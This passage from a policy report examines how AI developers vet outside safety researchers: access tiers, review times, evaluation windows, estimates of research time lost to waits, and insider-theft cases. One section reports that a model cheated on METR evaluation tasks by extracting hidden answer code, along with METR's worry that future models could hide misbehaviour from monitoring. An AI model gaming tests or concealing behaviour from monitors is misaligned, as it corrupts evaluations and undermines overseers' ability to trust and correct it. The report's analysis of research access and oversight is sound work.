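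Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers of access. Defense Access covers work such as malware analysis, Red Team Access covers authorised attacks that test an organisation's defences, and Specialized Access covers similar tests on critical systems such as power grids. Individuals can apply only for Defense Access. They describe their work, show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An outside company, Persona, checks the documents. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* states that IDs from most countries are acceptable. The programme has no citizenship rule like the one for US clearances.

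An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number, and attests that it has certain security controls, which for the two higher tiers include background checks. Anthropic therefore leaves the closest check of each person to the employer, and it has published no standard for what that check must cover. Once approved, the organisation can add people from the team it named without a new application, up to 75 in the Red Team tier and 25 in the Specialized tier.

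Security companies can supply the evidence for Red Team Access more easily than universities can. A testing firm can qualify with a recent credit for finding a publicly catalogued software flaw. Universities may apply to the programme, but Anthropic lists Red Team evidence only for testing firms, government teams and in-house teams. A university laboratory would probably have to apply as an in-house team and show something like a current security certificate or a paid bug bounty that had run for a year. The university's IT department is responsible for these, and it may not know about the laboratory's project.

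Anthropic reviews every Specialized application together with the US government. The government has also affected access more directly. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 was temporarily unavailable, and the company restored it to a set of US organisations after export controls ended and the government approved. Faster vetting by Anthropic would not have helped anyone waiting for that approval.

#### Decision times

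Anthropic's targets for review times have changed as the programme has grown. An earlier Anthropic page, *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude*, gave a target of two business days, and the October 2026 edition of *Cyber Verification Program* gave seven. By December the target was two days for Defense Access and two weeks for Red Team Access, with a warning that high demand was making Red Team reviews take longer. Specialized Access had no target.

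These figures are targets, and Anthropic does not publish how often it meets them. It can also meet a target by emailing a request for more information instead of a decision. After approval, an administrator usually has to turn on access, and customers who use Mythos through a cloud provider wait about five more business days. A Red Team applicant using a cloud provider would wait about three weeks in total even if Anthropic met its target.

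Applicants for a higher tier who already qualify for a lower one get lower-tier access while they wait. This resembles an interim clearance and helps most when the lower tier covers part of the project.

#### Refusals

The October edition lists general reasons why Anthropic might refuse an organisation. The organisation's main business may fall outside defensive security, or Anthropic may be unable to confirm what the organisation does. Anthropic also considers the local legal environment, including the risk that someone could force the organisation to hand over its access, and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

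Anthropic does not promise to tell a refused applicant which reason applied. The applicant can reapply after seven days, ideally with stronger evidence, but may have to guess what was missing. Anthropic has an appeal form for banned accounts and a help form for failed ID checks, but describes no separate way to appeal a refusal by the cyber programme.

### OpenAI's trusted-access schemes

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added higher tiers, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Individuals go through a government ID check. Since 1 September they have also needed a hardware-backed passkey (a login credential tied to a physical device), according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

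Passing the identity check does not guarantee approval. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* lists other factors, including the intended use, the risk, and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. The last has little to do with trustworthiness, so OpenAI could turn down an honest researcher with a small project in favour of someone whose work would reach more people.

Organisations use a separate form. In its Japanese version, *Trusted Access for Cyber の申請*, OpenAI acknowledges that it does not expect the checks to prevent every misuse, but expects them to reduce the risk substantially when combined with its other safeguards.

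An older OpenAI check, which some organisations encountered when they used its models through their own software, was narrower. It verified organisations rather than individual users, according to an analyst in IT Brew's *OpenAI's API verification for orgs a first step, say analysts* (2025). With such a check, OpenAI can identify which laboratory is sending requests but not which of its members typed them.

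OpenAI approves only organisations for trusted access in biology. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires proof of the applicant's identity, affiliation and authority to apply, and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. OpenAI also asks the organisation to confirm that it has basic controls against misuse by insiders, including background checks "where appropriate". An independent researcher would need an institution to apply on their behalf. An AI safety nonprofit might qualify, since the approved uses include biosecurity, but it would have to persuade OpenAI that biosecurity was part of its mission.

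A related scheme, OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, is open only to select institutions that already have service agreements. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause a lot of friction for researchers with beneficial aims, but says it prefers to be cautious where the same knowledge could do harm.

No comparable application scheme at Google has been found. IT Brew mentions administrator controls for Google's Gemini app, but those let a customer manage its own staff and don't give outsiders a way to ask Google for a less restricted model.

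### Programmes for scientists and safety researchers

These schemes are a poor fit for researchers who study the model itself. Anthropic's cyber programme, for example, relaxes only the cyber safeguards, so a researcher could not use it to study how a model behaves without any refusal training.

Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it would prioritise safety testers, among others, as it widened an earlier programme for selected organisations. The public tiers that followed are for security work. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes how Anthropic has also let more customers benefit from Mythos without using it directly, for instance by having it scan their code. This helps companies that want their software fixed, but safety researchers need to see how the model responds to their own requests.

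Other programmes make models cheaper to use. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* offers up to $50,000 in credits per project. It also has a team plan. The head of a laboratory must qualify for the plan and can then add the laboratory's other researchers. Applications for credits go through a biosecurity assessment, and under Anthropic's rules the decisions are final. According to the programme's help page, Anthropic gets too many applications to reply individually to those it turns down.

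The table covers the main schemes as of December 2026. "Not found" marks details that the developers do not appear to publish.

| Scheme | What the developer checks | Who decides | Who gets approval | Stated decision time | Explanation and appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic cyber, Defense Access | Identity, purpose, security controls; for organisations, legal environment | Anthropic | Person or institution | Two days | General reasons only; can reapply after seven days; appeal not found |
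| Anthropic cyber, Red Team Access | As above, plus testing record and an attestation of background checks | Anthropic | Institution | Two weeks, but running late | As above |
| Anthropic cyber, Specialized Access | As above, plus authority to test critical systems | Anthropic with the US government | Institution | No target | As above |
| Anthropic life sciences | Not found | Anthropic | Not found | Not found | Not found |
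| OpenAI cyber | Identity, purpose, risk, wider benefit; country not found | OpenAI | Person or institution | Not found | Not found |
| OpenAI biology | Identity, employer, purpose, an attestation of insider controls; country not found | OpenAI | Institution | Not found | Not found |
| OpenAI special life science access | Governance, biosafety, security, existing agreement; country not found | OpenAI | Institution | Not found | Not found |
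| Anthropic science credits | Research institution, scientific merit, biosecurity; country not found | Anthropic | Researcher | Not found | No individual reply; decision final |

Every developer in the table makes the final decision on access, sometimes with the government's help. None describes an independent appeals body like the one for US security clearances. The lack of one matters more for safety researchers than for ordinary customers, because safety researchers may publish findings that embarrass the company.

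### Reports from researchers

A security researcher described one refusal in the OpenAI forum post *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*. The researcher worked for a large company but wanted access for personal research. Persona accepted their identity documents, but OpenAI told them that either it could not verify their identity or their account was ineligible. Support staff said they could not escalate the case. The researcher also reported that Anthropic had verified them instantly.

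The researcher suspected a bug and may be right, but OpenAI might also have refused them deliberately, and the message would have looked the same. An applicant who cannot tell a software error from a security decision does not know whether to try again or give up.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) reported similar problems before the current schemes existed. Researchers without connections to a company might get no answer to an application, or a refusal without a reason. Longpre and colleagues reported a strong impression that knowing OpenAI employees helped, and suggested that companies might have a backlog because they had assigned few staff to applications.

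Their account draws on informal discussions among themselves and colleagues who evaluate AI models, so it gives no refusal rate. They were also arguing for legal and technical protection for independent researchers, which gave them a reason to emphasise bad experiences. It is still the best available description of what safety researchers in particular have faced. The forum post adds one case from a newer scheme. Anthropic's own warning about Red Team reviews is better evidence of delay than either the account or the post.

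None of this would support a figure for how many researchers have given up.

### Access for dangerous-capability evaluations

Before a developer releases a model, some outside researchers test whether it can help with serious harms, such as building a weapon. Developers have often arranged this testing by invitation. In their January 2026 paper, Charnock and colleagues propose a common way to describe the access these evaluators get. Their description combines the black-box, grey-box and white-box levels with the information the developer shares, such as its training data, its own test results and how its safeguards work.

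Their first level, AL1, gives black-box access and minimal information, and might suit a minor update to an existing model. AL2 gives grey-box access and substantial information, for a model significantly more capable than its predecessor. AL3 gives white-box access and comprehensive information, and might suit a very large jump in capability or a case where the decision to release depends on the evaluation.

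Charnock and colleagues interpret the levels as matching three standards in the EU's code of practice, which asks for "appropriate" access without defining it in detail. AL1 would be best practice, AL2 the state of the art, and AL3 something more innovative. They expect the standards to change.

The case for deeper access is that an evaluator who sees only a model's answers can miss a dangerous ability. The model may refuse a request it could have fulfilled, or do badly because the evaluator has not found the right way to ask. Seeing the model's internal activity can help the evaluator test it more thoroughly. More time and information can also keep an evaluator from overstating a danger and leading the developer to delay a safe model.

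Charnock and colleagues concede that each step up in access increases the risk of leaks and misuse. For example, an evaluator with grey-box access could work out a model's size from the probabilities it gives to possible next words. Sharing the developer's internal test results and design choices adds to the risk, because they would interest competitors.

They also concede that wider access takes staff time to build the controlled interface, write the agreements, supervise visits and answer evaluators' questions. A company may have nobody experienced in this work, or may need the same people elsewhere. Longer evaluations need more supervision and can interfere with a release date. Some tools that protect the model also add work. For example, one kind of secure computing arrangement requires everyone involved to be online at the same time.

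Charnock and colleagues conclude that companies can probably manage these burdens by borrowing methods from other industries, such as appointing one person to coordinate each evaluation. They also note that companies often volunteer for outside assessments, which suggests that the benefits might outweigh the burdens. However, this is weak support for AL3 because companies have mostly volunteered to give only limited access. A company that gains from a few days of black-box testing could still lose from giving an outsider full access to its best model.

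### Security checks, contracts and limited staff

Security checks, negotiations over legal terms, or a shortage of staff time at the developer may delay a researcher's access. Each delay has a different remedy, so it would be useful to know which is longest.

Basic identity checks seem to take the least time. The forum poster described instant verification, and Anthropic's two-day target covers the whole Defense Access decision. Checks on institutions probably take longer because a person has to examine the evidence, and joint reviews with the US government may take longer still. Anthropic says the joint reviews take longer than Red Team reviews but does not give an average.

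Contracts could cause long waits in some cases. OpenAI's terms for the cyber programme require organisations to cover certain costs if somebody misuses their access, and remove the usual limits on their liability, so a university's lawyers might object. The biology scheme also requires the person who signs to have every internal approval. If Carla Benning, the hypothetical machine-learning graduate, stayed at her university and wanted this access, she could spend a month getting a signature before OpenAI received her application, and OpenAI's records would not include that month.

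Charnock and colleagues suggest that common standards would reduce the time companies and evaluators spend negotiating. This implies that negotiation takes noticeable time, but they do not measure it. No published case appears to show a safety project starting late because of a contract.

Other evidence also points to limited staff. Anthropic attributes its late Red Team reviews to high demand, and it cannot answer everyone who applies to its science programme. Longpre and colleagues suspected a backlog two years earlier. Charnock and colleagues independently list staffing and security as the two main difficulties with wider access.

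It is difficult to tell from outside whether strict vetting or a shortage of reviewers is delaying applicants, because both can lengthen the wait. Suppose a company has 300 open applications and its reviewers decide 15 each working day. A new applicant would wait about 20 working days, even if each review took only two hours. The company could halve that wait by doubling the number of reviews it finished each day, without making any check less strict.

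Limited staff is therefore the best-supported explanation for delays in the public schemes, particularly Red Team Access. The evidence does not show that it is the main cause across developers, because no developer has published how long applications spend at each stage. A developer could find out by recording when an application arrives, when a reviewer opens it and when they decide, when both sides sign, and when the researcher first uses the model. It would also need to record the days it spends waiting for the applicant to reply.

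It is often unclear when a request for deep access to an unreleased model began, because an evaluator might raise the idea in conversation months before anyone sends a formal request. A developer that never answers also has no refusal to report. Evaluators could keep their own record of when they first asked, what access they asked for and when they got it. Several organisations could then combine their records, and they might be more willing to include failed requests if the developers weren't named.

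## Estimating the cost for AI safety research

With so little published about waits and withdrawals, anyone judging what vetting costs outside safety research has to estimate it. A rough estimate needs only four inputs:

usable research time = approved applicants × share eligible × share still willing after the wait × project months left

Approved applicants are people whose projects the developer has agreed to support if they pass vetting. The eligible share excludes anyone the rules bar from the start, for example because of citizenship. If a fraction h of the people waiting withdraws each month, a fraction (1 − h)^t remains after t months. Each project has a fixed end date, so each month of waiting removes a month of research, and a wait longer than the project leaves no time for research.

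Suppose a developer approves 100 eligible people for 12-month projects, and 5 percent of those waiting for vetting withdraw each month. Without vetting, the 100 people would provide 1,200 person-months of research.

- A one-week check takes 0.23 months and leaves 100 × 0.95^0.23 × 11.77, or about 1,160 person-months.
- A 45-day check, which is a target for faster vetting, takes about 1.5 months and leaves 100 × 0.95^1.5 × 10.5, or about 970.
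- A 243-day check, the average for contractors' Top Secret clearances that ClearanceJobs reported, takes about eight months. It leaves 100 × 0.95^8 × 4, or about 265.

The 5 percent rate is an assumption because no study has measured it for outside researchers. The table shows the calculation with other rates, and with 40 of the 100 people ineligible.

| Withdraw each month | Eligible | One-week check | 45-day check | 243-day check |
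|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100% | 1,172 | 1,019 | 340 |
| 5% | 100% | 1,163 | 972 | 265 |
| 10% | 100% | 1,149 | 897 | 172 |
| 2% | 60% | 703 | 611 | 204 |
| 5% | 60% | 698 | 583 | 159 |
| 10% | 60% | 689 | 538 | 103 |

The withdrawal rate makes little difference if the check takes a week, but over eight months, monthly rates of 2, 5 and 10 percent would mean losing 15, 34 and 57 percent of the researchers.

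Excluding 40 percent of applicants loses a lot of research time however fast the check is. At a 5 percent withdrawal rate, a one-week check with that exclusion leaves 698 person-months of research, while a 45-day check open to everyone leaves 972. The open check would do worse only if it took longer than about 110 days. A developer that accepts only citizens to speed up vetting, because their records may be easier to search, could therefore lose more research time than it saves.

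### Lost months and lost people

In the 243-day case, 34 of the 100 researchers withdraw and the other 66 have only four months left. If the developer persuaded all 34 to stay, usable time would rise from 265 person-months to 400. If funders instead extended the end dates to give the remaining 66 their full 12 months, it would rise to about 796. Lost project time therefore does more damage than withdrawals, even if 10 percent withdraw each month.

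When the wait is short, withdrawals can cause a larger loss than delay. This happens if more than about 8 percent of people withdraw each month, because each month of waiting takes about 8 percent of a 12-month project. With a 45-day check and 10 percent of people withdrawing each month, keeping everyone would recover about 153 person-months, while moving the end dates would recover 128.

Real waits also vary. If half the researchers waited four months and half waited twelve, the average would still be eight, but about 326 person-months would remain instead of 265, all of them from the researchers who waited four months.

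Person-months are a crude measure because research often produces little until late in a project. If a study takes six months to produce a result, the four months left after a 243-day check may be worth almost nothing.

### Fellowships and funded projects

Many people start in AI safety through a fellowship that is shorter than the average wait for a clearance. MATS, a programme that pairs researchers with experienced mentors, ran from 28 September to 4 December 2026 and scheduled its next round for 19 January to 10 April 2027. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track* covers almost the same dates as that next round, although research on AI governance rarely needs deep access to models. The Pivotal fellowship in London ran for two months in early 2026, according to a listing by Harvard FAS Career Services.

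The developers' own fellowships are somewhat longer. Anthropic's fellowship lasts four months, and OpenAI (2026) planned to run its first safety fellowship from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. MATS also offers funded extensions of 6 to 12 months, and more than 80 percent of the fellows who apply receive one.

The table shows how many days a fellow would have left if the check began on the first day.

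| Programme | Length in days | Left after one week | Left after 45 days | Left after 243 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pivotal, early 2026 | 61 | 54 | 16 | 0 |
| MATS, autumn 2026 | 68 | 61 | 23 | 0 |
| MATS and GovAI, winter 2027 | 82 | 75 | 37 | 0 |
| Anthropic | About 120 | 113 | 75 | 0 |
| OpenAI, 2026–27 | 145 | 138 | 100 | 0 |
| MATS six-month extension | About 180 | 173 | 135 | 0 |
| MATS twelve-month extension | 365 | 358 | 320 | 122 |

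Starting the check earlier would help if the wait were moderate. OpenAI promised to notify successful applicants by 25 July, 51 days before the fellowship began. A 45-day check started on 25 July would have finished with six days to spare, but a 243-day check would have lasted until late March, seven weeks after the fellowship ended.

However, a developer can't vet the purpose of the research until it knows what the project is. In the MATS group that works with Anthropic's researchers, fellows spend about a week trying out projects before they state their preferences. In autumn 2026, a 45-day check that began after that week would have left 16 days of the fellowship.

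A fellow who won an extension could finish a long check before the fellowship ended, but would spend much of the extension waiting. If the check began on the first day of the winter 2027 programme, it would end on 19 September. A six-month extension starting in late April would then have about five weeks left, and a twelve-month one about seven months. The fellow would also have to apply for vetting before knowing whether the extension would be granted.

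The cost to funders could also be large. MATS pays a stipend of $7,680 a month during an extension. If the 66 researchers who stayed through the 243-day check received that stipend and could do no useful work while they waited, the delay would cost funders about $4 million.

These losses are hypothetical at present. OpenAI gives its fellows credits for its models but no access to internal systems, and Anthropic expects its fellows to use mainly open-source models and public interfaces. The losses would become real if fellows needed vetted access for their projects.

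### Evaluations before a release

Evaluators who test a model before its release have even less time. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists the access periods that developers and evaluators had made public. miclchen used Claude Opus 4.6 for the research and spot-checked the results. The list omits models whose testing periods were not public, so the typical period may differ.

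Most of the recent periods on the list lasted between a few days and three weeks. The UK AI Security Institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, and SecureBio, which tests for biological risks, had eight days with GPT-5.5. A one-week security check would have taken longer than the Institute's entire period and left SecureBio with one day.

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, had one of the longest periods of pre-release access. It received an early version of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025, four weeks before the model's release. A 45-day security check started that day would have finished 17 days after the release.

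Losing one week out of three probably reduces an evaluation's value by more than a third. Charnock and colleagues report that evaluators with three weeks or less usually lack time to design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat failed ones, and can often find only obvious weaknesses. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, declined to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop.

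An evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows why evaluators may need to repeat tests. METR (2026) tried to estimate how long software tasks could get, in human working time, before the model failed half of them. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden code that revealed the answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. Throwing out the cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Repairing those tasks and running them again would take an evaluator more time, though METR did not blame the problem on a shortage of time.

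A researcher who passes vetting after a model's launch also cannot affect whether or when the model was released, though they can still find flaws for the company to fix. Anthropic says in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that outside evaluators contribute to its judgements of risk and its decision to launch.

Vetting delays organisations less when they evaluate one model after another. METR accounts for six of the entries on miclchen's list. If a developer lets an approval carry over to later models, an evaluator loses time on its first evaluation and little on the next five. New evaluators would face most of the delay, which could leave developers relying on the same few organisations.

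Faster vetting would not help evaluators whom a developer refuses to admit. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to let the UK AI Security Institute test Mythos 5.1 before release. The institute's staff would therefore never have been among the approved applicants in the calculation above.

### How long a model stays current

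The model may also be out of date by the time a researcher passes vetting. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, replaced it with Fable 5.1 after 84 days, and released Fable 5.2 after another 69. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on 5 March, GPT-5.5 on 23 April, then GPT-5.6, and GPT-6 Astra on 3 September (Willison, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra*). OpenAI's releases were about 61 days apart on average.

At this pace, a 45-day check would usually finish before the next release, but it would take up more than half of the model's time as the newest version. Someone who applied to study Fable 5 on the day it came out and waited 243 days would start on 7 February 2027, at least two versions behind.

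They could still do the study, because developers keep selling older models for a while. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* labels the model "legacy" and promises not to retire it before 9 June 2027, which would leave at least four months. That promise covers the version on general sale, and a special version with fewer safeguards might be retired sooner.

Retiring a model ends any study that still needs access to it. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for public models and acknowledges that researchers lose access for ongoing and comparative studies. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic announced that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 two months later. A researcher who began a 243-day security check that day would finish it six months after the model was retired.

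How much a vetting delay matters depends on the research. A researcher studying how deception shows up in a model's internal activity may learn as much from a model that is six months old as from the latest one, but testing whether the current safeguards stop an attack requires the current model.

### Where the comparison with government hiring breaks down

Outside researchers differ in several ways from the contractors' staff behind the 243-day figure, and some of the differences would make the losses smaller.

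An outside researcher usually has a job already. If Carla Benning stayed at her university and applied to study a developer's model, she could keep working and earning while she waited. She would have less reason to withdraw than if she were waiting without a salary to start at the defence laboratory. LawAI, a research organisation, proposes a similar arrangement for emergencies, in which the government would clear AI experts in advance while they kept their ordinary jobs, then call on them in a crisis. The wait would then do little harm, provided it ended before the crisis began.

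But Benning could also abandon her project more easily than a recruit could give up on a government job, because she might only have to change topic, while the recruit would have to find another job. She might not tell the developer she had moved on, and could leave her application open in case it succeeded. The monthly withdrawal rate could therefore be higher or lower for outside researchers than for recruits, and we could not tell which from federal data.

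Open-weight models, which anyone can download and study in full, make switching even easier. More than 200 people have joined Anthropic's fellowship since early 2025, and over 65 percent have published work from it. Some fellows built and released a method that other researchers can use on supported models to trace some of the internal steps a model takes to reach an answer. Researchers can therefore keep studying models' internals without access to a developer's newest system, although their results may not apply to it.

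The calculation overstates the loss whenever researchers do useful work while they wait or after they withdraw. The 243-day check removes 935 of the original 1,200 person-months. If the researchers spend that time on other safety work that is 70 percent as valuable, the net loss is 30 percent of 935, or about 280 person-months. If the other work is 90 percent as valuable, the net loss is about 94.

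For some questions, researchers have no good substitute for access to a company's internal systems. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported GPT-5.6 Sol's bad behaviour, but it worried that future models might learn to hide such behaviour from monitoring. It concluded that outsiders would need deep access to the company's internal systems to rule this out, and that an ordinary evaluation before release would not be enough. Open-weight models would be of little help because the question is about one company's models and how they are monitored.

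Researchers can also prepare while they wait. If they spend the first three months of a 12-month project building tools and testing them on open-weight models, a 45-day check would not delay the project. A 243-day check would still take up five of the nine months that require deep access.

Private checks may take far less time than clearances. Anthropic's published targets for its two lower tiers of cyber access are two days and two weeks. If a check took two weeks and 5 percent of researchers withdrew, a group of 100 would keep about 1,127 of its 1,200 person-months, a loss of 6 percent. The 243-day estimate would apply only if a developer or government required something close to a full clearance, perhaps for people who handle model weights.

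Developers can also admit non-citizens, but a government can overrule them. On 12 June 2026 the US government prohibited Anthropic from giving any non-US national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and Anthropic cut off every customer in response. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June. For part of that time the eligible share was zero, because even US citizens whom Anthropic had already vetted had no access.

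### When a few people matter most

Losing 34 of 100 researchers can cut a small field's research by more than a third, because some projects depend on particular people. MATS has 631 alumni, and 75 percent of those who finished before 2026 work in AI safety or security. They are spread across subjects from biosecurity to policy, so any one technical speciality may have very few of them.

Suppose a project needs all three members of its team, and each has a 5 percent chance of withdrawing in any month. The chance that none has withdrawn is 97 percent after a one-week check, 79 percent after 45 days, and 29 percent after 243 days. Most such teams would therefore lose at least one member during a 243-day check, even though two-thirds of the individual researchers would stay.

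The calculation assumes that the three decide independently, but colleagues often leave together. If they always made the same decision, the chance of keeping the whole team through the long check would rise to 66 percent. If they left, though, the whole line of work would be lost.

### Which inputs matter most

The table starts from the 243-day case with a 5 percent withdrawal rate, which leaves 265 person-months, and changes one input at a time.

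| Input | Basis | Result with another value |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 243 days | Measured, but for contractors' staff | 972 if the wait is 45 days |
| 5 percent withdraw each month | Guess | 340 at 2 percent; 172 at 10 percent |
| Everyone is eligible | Choice by the developer or government | 159 if 60 percent are eligible |
| Projects last 12 months | Longest MATS extension | 0 at 6 months; 1,061 of a possible 2,400 at 24 months |
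| 100 people approved | Invented | Changes in proportion |

Eligibility rules could reduce the available person-months by more than the table suggests. If a developer admitted only citizens and permanent residents, and they made up 37.1 percent of applicants, as they do of new US computer science doctorate recipients, 98 person-months would remain. The loss would grow if ineligible applicants learned they were excluded only at the end of the check, after waiting eight months.

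When a check takes months, the estimate depends more on the length of the wait and the length of the project than on the withdrawal rate. A developer can find the first in its own records and the second in applicants' proposals, so it can decide that an eight-month check is too slow for a six-month project without knowing exactly how many people withdraw. When a check takes a week, eligibility rules matter far more than the wait or withdrawals.

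The value of the work that researchers do instead is the hardest input to measure, and it could shrink the estimated loss by a factor of ten. A developer could ask applicants what they would study without access, then ask those who withdrew or ran out of time what they did. Independent reviewers could compare those projects with the original proposals without knowing which researchers had received access.

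## What vetting prevents, and whether more time improves it

A long check can take up most of a safety research group's working time, but admitting one wrong person could do far more harm. A delayed project can often start later or switch to another model. A developer can close the account of a researcher who misuses its interface, but it cannot get back stolen model weights. The thief can retrain the model and give copies to anyone, and an arrest would not retrieve those copies.

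Light checks may also attract dishonest applicants. A foreign intelligence service will look for the easiest way to steal a model, and a research scheme that requires little more than an ID could become that way. A developer that has had no thefts so far therefore can't assume that next year's applicants will be as honest as last year's. Safety researchers also have reason to favour careful checks, because a leak by one evaluator might lead developers to shut out the rest.

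These are good reasons to vet people before they get access to a model's weights, but they justify a longer check only if the extra time would reveal something.

### A theft at Google

Google hired Linwei Ding as a software engineer in May 2019. Between about May 2022 and April 2023 he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to his personal cloud account, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The documents described the chips, networking and software that Google uses to train large AI models. During that period he discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, then began setting up his own. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned.

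In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. The judge later threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding intended or knew he would benefit the Chinese government, Reuters reported in *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), but the theft counts stood. Ding was sentenced to one year minus a day in prison and ordered to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reports that his lawyer told the jury Ding never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents. Ding is appealing.

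Vetting Ding before he joined would probably not have caught him. Even an eight-month investigation starting in May 2019 would have ended more than two years before the first upload, and the contacts with start-ups that prosecutors described also date from 2022 onwards. A rule admitting only US citizens would have excluded Ding, a Chinese national, but also his honest compatriots.

Google had a better chance of catching him while he worked there. Software that blocked uploads to personal cloud accounts might have stopped the copying early. Vetting at the start may work better for outside researchers, since someone with three months of access has less time to change allegiance than an employee who stays three years.

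A more recent case is still before the courts. In October 2026 the Department of Justice announced a federal charge against an OpenAI engineer over a secret recording device behind a television in an executive conference room (*Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data (Tucker, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*, 2026). If the charge is true, vetting could have caught a plan only if the engineer already had one when OpenAI hired him. Researchers who spoke to DiMolfetta and Croxton for *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* (2026) concluded instead that AI companies need tighter controls on what employees can access.

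### What refusal rates can and cannot prove

The rate of denials and revocations for defence and contractor applicants has always been around 1.5 percent, according to ClearanceJobs' *State of the Security Clearance Process* (2022). The National Security Agency rejected 7.2 percent of applicants in fiscal year 2013 and 5.7 percent the year before, according to Security Magazine.

A refusal rate of 1.5 percent may understate the effect of vetting because it leaves out most of the ways vetting can keep someone out. Suppose 200 people apply and 12 of them have a serious problem. Five withdraw when an investigator asks about it, the personnel office cancels four cases before anyone decides on a clearance, and adjudicators refuse the other three. The agency would report a refusal rate of 1.6 percent (3 of 191 decisions), although vetting had kept out 6 percent of the applicants. It would have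 no record of people who read the questionnaire and decided not to apply.

Differences in counting also make agencies hard to compare. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Fiscal Year 2017 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* gives refusal rates for ten unnamed intelligence agencies, ranging from zero to 5.9 percent. The center attributes the differences to the agencies' procedures. Some drop a case as soon as a suitability review finds an automatic disqualifier, so the case never counts as a refusal. Others consider everything during the clearance decision, so they report higher rates.

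A high refusal rate would not prove that vetting works, because the people refused may be harmless. Suppose 10 of 10,000 applicants are spies, and a check flags nine of them but also 5 percent of everyone else. The agency would refuse about 509 people, roughly 5 percent of applicants, and about 500 of them would be honest. It could raise its refusal rate by flagging more honest people, without catching the tenth spy.

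To find out whether a check works, an agency would need to know what the people it refused would have done, which it can't observe directly. But it could test parts of the process, for example by giving investigators invented cases with hidden problems and counting how many of the problems they find.

### Checks that nobody finished or acted on

Several recent failures happened after the checks had raised a concern. *The Denial Was Final. The Removal Had No Owner* (2026), a post on the blog Bureaucracy Times, describes a September 2026 report by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general on US Citizenship and Immigration Services, the agency that decides asylum and residency cases. According to the post, 14 employees held national security positions after officials had denied or revoked their clearances or eligibility. Ten stayed for an average of about seven years after that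 decision. In March 2025 the security office told one supervisor that an asylum officer had no appeals left and had to leave a sensitive post, but the officer was still there in June.

Newhouse (2026), in *Dozens of federal immigration employees stayed in sensitive positions despite security concerns*, reported that the department disputed the findings. It denied that the employees had held these positions for years "without appropriate vetting" and said they had no access to classified information or sensitive duties. The inspector general replied that the agency had never documented those restrictions. Officials had vetted these 14 people, so longer investigations would not have fixed the problem. Some of the decisions may also have been too harsh, since two of the 14 later received favourable ones. The audit separately found 18 employees with no suitability decision on file after an average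 of two years in the job.

A November report by the same inspector general found that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had failed to enforce its screening rules for airport badges at about 20 airports, according to Newhouse (2026) in *Airport workers got security badges before TSA completed background checks, watchdog finds*. Bureaucracy Times' *TSA Let Uncleared Airport Workers Access Secure Areas, Watchdog Finds* (2026) describes one airport that gave a worker a badge on 27 November 2023, before the check was complete. TSA sent a "Do Not Issue" notice 16 days later because it had not established that the worker was eligible, but the airport left the badge active until the following May. The report did not establish that the worker had committed a crime or was a confirmed terrorist threat.

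In this case, a wait of about two weeks would have kept the badge from a worker whose eligibility was in doubt. Most of the exposure came during the five months when the airport did not act on the answer. Other violations lasted up to 1,082 days, and no airport operator was fined for issuing badges early. An AI company could make a similar mistake if its reviewers and the engineers who switch access on and off used separate records.

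Checks can also fail because the right data are missing. In 2015 the inspector general found that TSA had missed at least 73 airport workers with terrorism-related codes because rules on sharing watchlists kept it from receiving all the records (The Week, *At least 73 airline workers should have been disqualified by the TSA*). Spending longer on those applications would not have revealed the codes. An AI company has even less access to government records, so past a certain point a longer private check may only repeat the same searches.

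Even a completed check can pass someone who later leaks. Jack Teixeira, a member of the Massachusetts Air National Guard, received a Top Secret clearance in 2021 and began sharing classified information in an online chat group the next year. A court sentenced him to 15 years in prison in 2024. An Air Force investigation found that members of his unit saw him seek out intelligence he did not need for his job and did not fully report it. Prompt reports could have shortened the leak by months.

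### Time spent investigating and time spent in a queue

Time can make a check more thorough only when it is spent investigating, such as when an investigator interviews Carla Benning's former landlord or waits for a court to send a record. The government learns nothing about her while her case waits for an investigator to become free.

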